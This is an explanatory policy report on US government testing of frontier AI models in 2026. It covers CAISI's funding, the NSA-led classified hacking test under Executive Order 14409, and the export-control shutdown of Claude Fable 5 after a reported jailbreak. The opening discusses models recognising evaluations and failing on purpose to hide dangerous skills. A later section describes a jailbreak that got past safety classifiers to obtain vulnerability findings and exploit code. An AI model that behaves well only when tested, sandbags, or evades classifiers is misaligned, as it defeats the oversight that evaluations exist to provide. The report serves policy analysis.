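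A model can also do better on a test than it would in practice if the test's questions were in its training data. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, and a spokesman for Scale gave this reason for keeping the data behind its chemistry test private. However, private questions also make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In an experimental OpenAI training run described in September 2025, the rate at which the model showed signs of recognising this rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. It might also fail on purpose to hide a dangerous skill, and testers would struggle to tell this from a real inability.

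The size of the error depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model would act against its instructions in 5% of cases, but never when it recognised a test. If it recognised a random 2% of the tests, the testers would measure a rate of 4.9%. If it recognised a random 20.6%, they would measure about 4.0%, which is still close to the true rate. But if the recognised tests were the ones in which it would otherwise misbehave, the testers might see no bad behaviour.

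The OpenAI figures come from a single experimental run, so they do not show how often released models recognise CAISI's tests. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, and some models may recognise a test without revealing it. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, read the model's written reasoning and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. That comparison is possible only after release, and CAISI's agreements provide for assessments then. Hacking challenges are obviously artificial but still useful for measuring skill, as long as the model performs to its full ability. Tests of whether an agent will stay within its instructions are more vulnerable, because an agent that behaves well only when tested would pass them.

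### Money, leadership and a founding law

CAISI has few resources for this work. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Companies with far more money compete for the same specialists.

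The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, oversaw the May agreements but resigned in July after about three months. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the departure came at a delicate moment for federal AI policy. The head of NIST then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

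By October the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. In October the centre published voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents during training and testing. But it had stopped publishing evaluations, and since August members of Congress had been asking why.

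The White House was also taking closer control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the centre's leaders had been told to report informally to a White House office.

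Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because officials who receive test results directly are more likely to act on them but also have more opportunity to interfere with them. Regular publication would make interference easier to detect, so the end of published evaluations is more worrying than the move.

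Congress could give the centre more protection by establishing it in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 18 with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

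Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on hiring technical experts, which is 15 according to PolicyRisk's summary. An authorisation only sets the amount that Congress may later provide, so even a law authorising $100 million a year would not guarantee the money.

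Obernolte had already proposed $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 in a broader draft bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, FedScoop reported in June. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would also let the centre pay technical experts above normal government limits. The draft attracted more opposition than the narrower bill because it would override some state AI laws.

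According to PolicyRisk, H.R. 9363 would require the centre to get a company's consent before publishing information the company had shared, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company. These protections would last five years. Developers might share more on those terms, but regulators could not act on a test result alone, even if it revealed a serious danger.

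## The executive order of June 2026 and its classified test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two weeks before Obernolte introduced his bill to write CAISI into law. The order gave the most sensitive part of testing, deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking, to the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than to CAISI. Developers may then let the government examine those models before any other outside organisation has them. Participation is formally voluntary, but critics doubt that a developer can safely refuse.

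### The draft Trump would not sign

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the risks of models such as Mythos Preview, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that the office was discussing a plan for mandatory Pentagon testing, but only of AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos Preview with another 70 organisations, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

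Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the order Trump signed in June. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its release to trusted partners, the organisations that receive a powerful model before the public does. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30.

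The number of days matters to developers because their leads are short. If open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch AI estimated in May, a 90-day wait would use up three-quarters of a developer's lead, and a 30-day wait would use up a quarter. The actual delay would be shorter if the government examined the model while the developer was still finishing its own tests.

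Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because the rest of the text was almost unchanged. The government would still decide which models were covered, and companies still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". It justified government involvement by arguing that more capable models create security problems that agencies and companies have to handle together. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the new scrutiny, saying that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and more or less announced that he had built a cyber weapon (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic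 limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

### How a model comes to be covered

Section 3(a) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the level of skill at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding whether a model qualifies.

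The law firm Ropes & Gray called it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, would lead the evaluation of commercial products. The NSA was an obvious choice for a test of hacking, because it breaks into foreign networks and knows which skills matter against well-defended targets. But it has less experience than NIST in explaining its decisions to companies or the public.

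Unlike Biden's compute threshold, the NSA's threshold can catch a small model that someone has cheaply modified to be good at hacking. But the NSA can't test a model until the developer has a working version and provides it.

A capability threshold also needs regular review, because models improve quickly. Suppose the NSA set it at the ability to complete hacking tasks that take a human expert ten hours. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as the British AI Security Institute estimated in February, the successors of a model limited to two-hour tasks today will pass the threshold in about 11 months. The Director could keep the threshold and have many more models to test, or raise it and stop testing models as skilled as those that caused the alarm. Raising it would make sense only if defenders had fixed the flaws that such models can find.

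### An imagined model, day by day

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give it access to a covered model, and work with it to choose the trusted partners. The timetable below follows a hypothetical model. Of its intervals, the order sets only the 30-day limit, and the rest are invented.

| Day | What happens | Timing under the order |
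|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks whether its model is covered | Any time during development |
| 11 | The NSA Director decides that it is | No deadline |
| 15 | The two sides agree terms, and agencies get access | No deadline |
| 45 | Trusted partners get access | Agencies may have the model for up to 30 days before this |
| 75 | The public gets access | The developer decides |

The government would have this model for 60 days before the public did. Under the order's text, however, the developer could release the model to the public on day 46, leaving trusted partners a single day to look for flaws in their own systems. Many accounts of the order describe the process differently. Breaking Defense (2026), for instance, wrote that agencies and trusted partners would both have early access for 30 days before publication. That would give partners in the example the model from day 45 to day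 75, whatever the developer preferred.

The partners' early access matters more for defence than the government's, because software makers and hospitals can use it to repair their systems. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to repair on average. A partner that received the model a week before the public would therefore still be working on many of its repairs when attackers got it.

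Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the agencies three days and stay within the order's terms. If the developer planned to release a model directly to the public, without going to trusted partners first, the order sets no date from which to count back. The framework may fill these gaps.

If the agencies discovered on day 40 that the model could shut down a power grid, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but Section 3 gives them no power to stop the release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

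Access also carries risks for the developer. Officials might ask probing questions about how the company built and trained the model, and a leak could help its competitors. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal computer systems holding sensitive details about several companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers. The order promises protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but the framework is to set their terms.

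### Repairs, spies and prosecutors

The order's other main provisions apply whether or not a developer takes part. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from duplicating searches for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, rank repairs by urgency and help distribute them. These tasks address the backlog of unchecked and unrepaired flaws that Project Glasswing exposed.

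But checking thousands of reports takes skilled staff, and the order came with no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Litigants might also subpoena the information that companies share, Ropes & Gray warns, although a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect some of it.

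The NSA's part in the clearinghouse creates a conflict of interest. The agency gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in foreign computers, which often run the same software as American ones. When the clearinghouse repairs a flaw, the NSA may lose a way into a foreign network. Trump's order does not explain how the agency should choose between repairing a flaw and exploiting it.

Trump also told CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This would help some of the small organisations that did not get early access to Mythos Preview.

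In the summer the White House launched Gold Eagle, a separate effort to coordinate AI-based cyber defence. The Next Web described the testing framework as a companion to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle looks for vulnerabilities, while the framework identifies models powerful enough for the government to review.

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the government's own use of AI. He directed defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, and to make sure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. He also told the NSA and other agencies to help AI companies protect their data centres. The NSA is therefore examining products that its own employees want to use. This gives it a practical reason to learn what each model can do, but also a reason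 unrelated to public safety to want early access.

Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes during a break-in. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and creates no new crime. Prosecutors would still be largely unable to reach gangs abroad.

The instruction explicitly includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. Ropes & Gray advises companies to check whether they could be liable if their own agents exceed their authorised access. A prosecutor would have difficulty bringing a case over an agent that broke into another firm's server against the wishes of the agent's owner, because the main computer crime law generally requires a person to have gained access knowingly or intentionally. In 2021 the Supreme Court also interpreted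 that law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search.

### The framework that nobody published

On August 3 a White House official said that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it.

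The administration went over the framework the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that people at the meetings discussed open-source models but did not reveal what they had decided. Open-weight models are the hardest case for the framework, because nobody can withdraw one if the partners find a danger after its release.

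The framework was unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

That last question affects Britain most, because its AI Security Institute has tested several leading American models. The administration has reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before the institute does. Going second would matter little to the British unless it left them too little time. If a developer set aside 30 days for all government testing and the Americans used 25, for example, the British would have five. Governments would then lose some of the benefit of a second team, which may use different tests and notice what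 the first missed.

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards letting companies police themselves. The accord did not repeal the June order, so companies now have two voluntary schemes to consider. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

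The NSA has continued to work with AI companies. On December 2 the agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate, widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the government's call to upgrade encryption, according to AP's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). Few civilian agencies could have judged such discoveries, so the episode supports involving the NSA, though not necessarily letting it decide which models are covered.

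### Reviews of new models

The government began reviewing models before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on June 26 but limited it to a small group of trusted partners at the administration's request. O'Brien reported that the administration had to approve these partners, which would also let it exclude some, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part.

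OpenAI was openly unhappy with the limited launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, began his announcement of it with "Bad news". The company said that this kind of process was a temporary step and should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration agreed to a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day, 13 days after the limited preview.

Google was more accommodating, saying on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. On August 27, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wanted access to all AI models, and that its deputy director had not said which companies were taking part in the programme. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing a week later, had gone through the classified test.

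### Gaps in coverage

The Congressional Research Service identified several ways dangerous models could escape review. Major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the testing period might be too short to reveal the risks.

The possibility that American companies will refuse to join is probably the smallest of these problems. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that the leading US developers will probably join, if only to prevent stricter regulation later. Their attendance at the August meeting is consistent with that prediction, but it doesn't show that they will hand over their models.

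Foreign developers are much less likely to join. Ropes & Gray points out that sending a model to an American intelligence agency for classified tests could cause legal and security problems in the developer's home country. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to consider it, so American agencies would have to keep testing Chinese open-weight models after their release.

The order focuses on hacking, so it also leaves CAISI's voluntary agreements to cover government tests of whether models can help with biological weapons. That focus makes the scheme easier to run, though, because the NSA has little reason to be good at evaluating advice about biological viruses.

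### One agency as author and judge

The NSA Director leads the process of setting the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this makes the scheme less credible, because no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes.

Such mistakes are likely near the threshold even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the NSA treated a model as covered when it completed a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be covered about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would be missed about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, these errors would fall to about 3% and 2%. If a second team repeated the test and got a different answer, the Director would at least know that the case was close.

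The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense.

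Its proposal would protect the test more from developers' influence than from the government's. The research centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to contradict it. They could still catch technical errors, which would justify a few extra days for a model near the threshold, but a second assessment of a model that passed every attempt would mostly waste time.

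The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expects the choice of partners to affect competition, since some companies would get the most capable models before their rivals. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines officials secretly granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democrats before an election. That would fit poorly with the order's text, which ties the choice of partners to secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure and gives developers a part in choosing them. But without published criteria, a rejected applicant would find it hard to show unfair treatment, and the order gives nobody a right to sue under it.

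### What the government has reason to hide

On August 3 a White House official said the government would not broadcast information to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complained that only participating companies would see the details.

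The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models on published ones and attackers could learn what worries the NSA. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to hold back a model's performance to stay just below the threshold, but it also prevents them from planning their release schedules.

Neither reason applies to the rules on who can become a partner, how long a decision takes or how agencies protect a company's secrets. Trump's order does not classify the framework, and officials could publish most of these rules without revealing anything about the tests. Publication would most help small developers outside the August meetings, because they may need to know how the process works before they have a model worth testing.

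In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to press reports cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This left the public with less information from the government's civilian testers just as a classified test was about to begin.

### Whether developers can refuse

The Center for American Progress argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. It says officials showed with Anthropic that they were willing to force a model off the market, then decided who could use GPT-5.6 Sol, and later decided when the public could have it. It does not claim that any one of these steps created a licensing system. OpenAI could legally refuse, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic.

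The newsletter hightechir emphasises rewards more than threats. Developers have to approach the government to learn whether their models are covered, and those that take part help choose the partners who get early access. On this view, a company might join for commercial reasons even without fearing punishment. The newsletter also considers that the framework could become irrelevant because no one is required to use it.

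The GPT-5.6 Sol review shows that OpenAI was willing to delay a launch at the administration's request, though the delay lasted less than two weeks. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which did not yet exist. Because OpenAI agreed, the case also does not show how officials would have responded to a refusal. If a leading developer declined a review, released its model and suffered no retaliation, the framework would look much more voluntary than its critics believe.

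Section 3(c) gives developers limited protection. It prevents officials from claiming licensing power under Section 3, but not from using powers Congress granted in other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

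## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions 18 days later. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial model that the public was already using.

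### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, a successor to the Mythos Preview that the company had kept from the public in April. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was released to the public. Anyone who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had much the same hacking tool as a trusted partner.

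Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier blocks a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

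*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the White House learned of the jailbreak. Amazon told Anthropic about it promptly. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

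The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. In both accounts, the two models were still online when Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

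### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national within the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick applied this rule to the two models, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian employee in San Francisco use Fable 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

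The restriction took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A user's internet address shows their rough location but not their citizenship. Collecting passports from millions of people would have taken far longer than an evening. It would also have misclassified permanent residents, whom the export rules generally do not count as foreign persons.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build a model into their own software. An American bank's programming tool might send requests from 500 employees through one account. If one employee were foreign, Anthropic could break the rule without knowing who had typed the request. The bank might not realize the rule was being broken either, if its tool had switched automatically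 to Anthropic's newest model.

Anthropic had less than five hours between receiving the letter and shutting off access. With several weeks' notice, it could perhaps have kept some customers by asking them to certify that all their users were American.

A rule based on nationality was also badly suited to the danger, because a jailbreak works as well for Americans as for foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to follow the letter exactly, an American extortionist could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Several European politicians concluded that their countries needed their own models.

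### A private letter under export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department usually publishes rules listing which items need a licence and for which destinations. It can also privately tell a single company that a particular export needs one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and a public rule often follows.

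The government did not publish the June 12 letter, so lawyers at first had to infer its legal basis. Bloomberg News then saw a copy. According to its report, which The Straits Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick cited provisions on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

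Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items at unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The administration's letter therefore relied partly on the risk of diversion, while the public argument was almost entirely about the jailbreak.

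Applying these powers to a released model was new because exporting a model ordinarily means sending its parameters abroad, and Fable 5's users never receive the parameters. They send text to a server and get text back. A January 2025 Biden administration rule would have controlled exports of some closed models' parameters, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).

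The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in 2026, and cloud companies have relied on them. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

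Another difficulty was that the regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to use that worry to justify a worldwide restriction.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also said it might conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. The withdrawal of the controls may have left the court with nothing to overturn. If so, the legal question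 will remain open until the department sends a similar letter.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had shared the report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with what the report contained and that defenders need this kind of help from AI models.

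This is good evidence that the reported answers added little to what attackers could already do. A Chinese intelligence officer who could get the same help from a Chinese model would have gained almost nothing from Fable 5.

But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained with their technique, and it might be able to do more. Testing that would mean using it on targets that defeat weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to a Mythos-class model, but it did not publish tests detailed enough for outsiders to check this. Officials who first heard of the jailbreak on Thursday evening could not have known by Friday afternoon whether it could do more. Their uncertainty justified asking for a pause of a few days while CAISI or the NSA tested the technique, but it is harder to see how it justified a worldwide licence requirement with no end date.

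The administration also had reason to doubt Anthropic's reassurances. In May the company said no developer had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos Preview, yet it released Fable 5 within weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the restrictions would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

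Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* described a different problem with the company's defence. Experts who supported Anthropic argued that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which seemed to conflict with the company's warnings about its own models. The two positions are compatible if the safeguards work, because the warnings were about the model without them. The main disagreement is therefore about how strong the safeguards are.

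Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government did it to every company. Every safeguard in the industry is open to jailbreaks that extract some information in specific circumstances, so requiring perfect resistance would stop every release. However, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set and were not national security threats. On that reading, the standard would have stopped only the most capable models, though it would have applied to more companies as their models improved.

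The order may have had a more serious reason. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would explain why Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

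Anthropic was the only company to receive such a letter, and it was already in a legal fight with the government. The Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American business. The designation barred military units and contractors doing Pentagon work from using the models.

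Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus dates both actions to February 2026. The company sued in March. By early July a judge had thrown out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), but the lawsuit continued.

Sacks denied that the export controls had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. He had previously accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI risks to win regulations that suited it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the move was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "simply cartoonish" either way.

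Some of the evidence suggests that the administration acted out of caution. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Fable 5 was the only Mythos-class model on general sale. Two weeks later the administration also persuaded OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had a much easier time, because the administration made that request before the release and did not use export controls.

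Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* account in which the trouble began before Fable 5 was released. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would receive Mythos Preview. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. By the time Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

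If that account is right, Amazon's report gave the NSA a chance to get something it already wanted. The NSA's interest in who could use the models also fits the letter's restriction on foreigners, which makes little sense as a response to a jailbreak. Hostility to Anthropic could still have played a part, because officials who already distrusted the company were less likely to accept its explanation that day.

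### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5, so it stayed offline longer than Mythos 5, even though it had more safeguards. The government knew who the Mythos 5 partners were, which makes the difference easier to understand.

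The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" was striking because the administration had issued an executive order four weeks earlier whose testing provisions disclaimed any power to license new models.

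The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker could keep trying, but dozens of blocked requests might alert the company. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The classifier may still matter less than the figure suggests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those tests were accurate, the new classifier withheld very little from attackers, although it gave the administration a visible fix.

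Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no figures from those tests. If this account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the department's restrictions.

The company acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many. Even a small error rate can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of every million coding requests are malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Some of those would come from defenders trying to fix their own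 software.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. These promises go further than the voluntary terms of the June executive order. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to make them, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus warns investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again.

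### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the administration had no common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Anthropic proposes that assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores.

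| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

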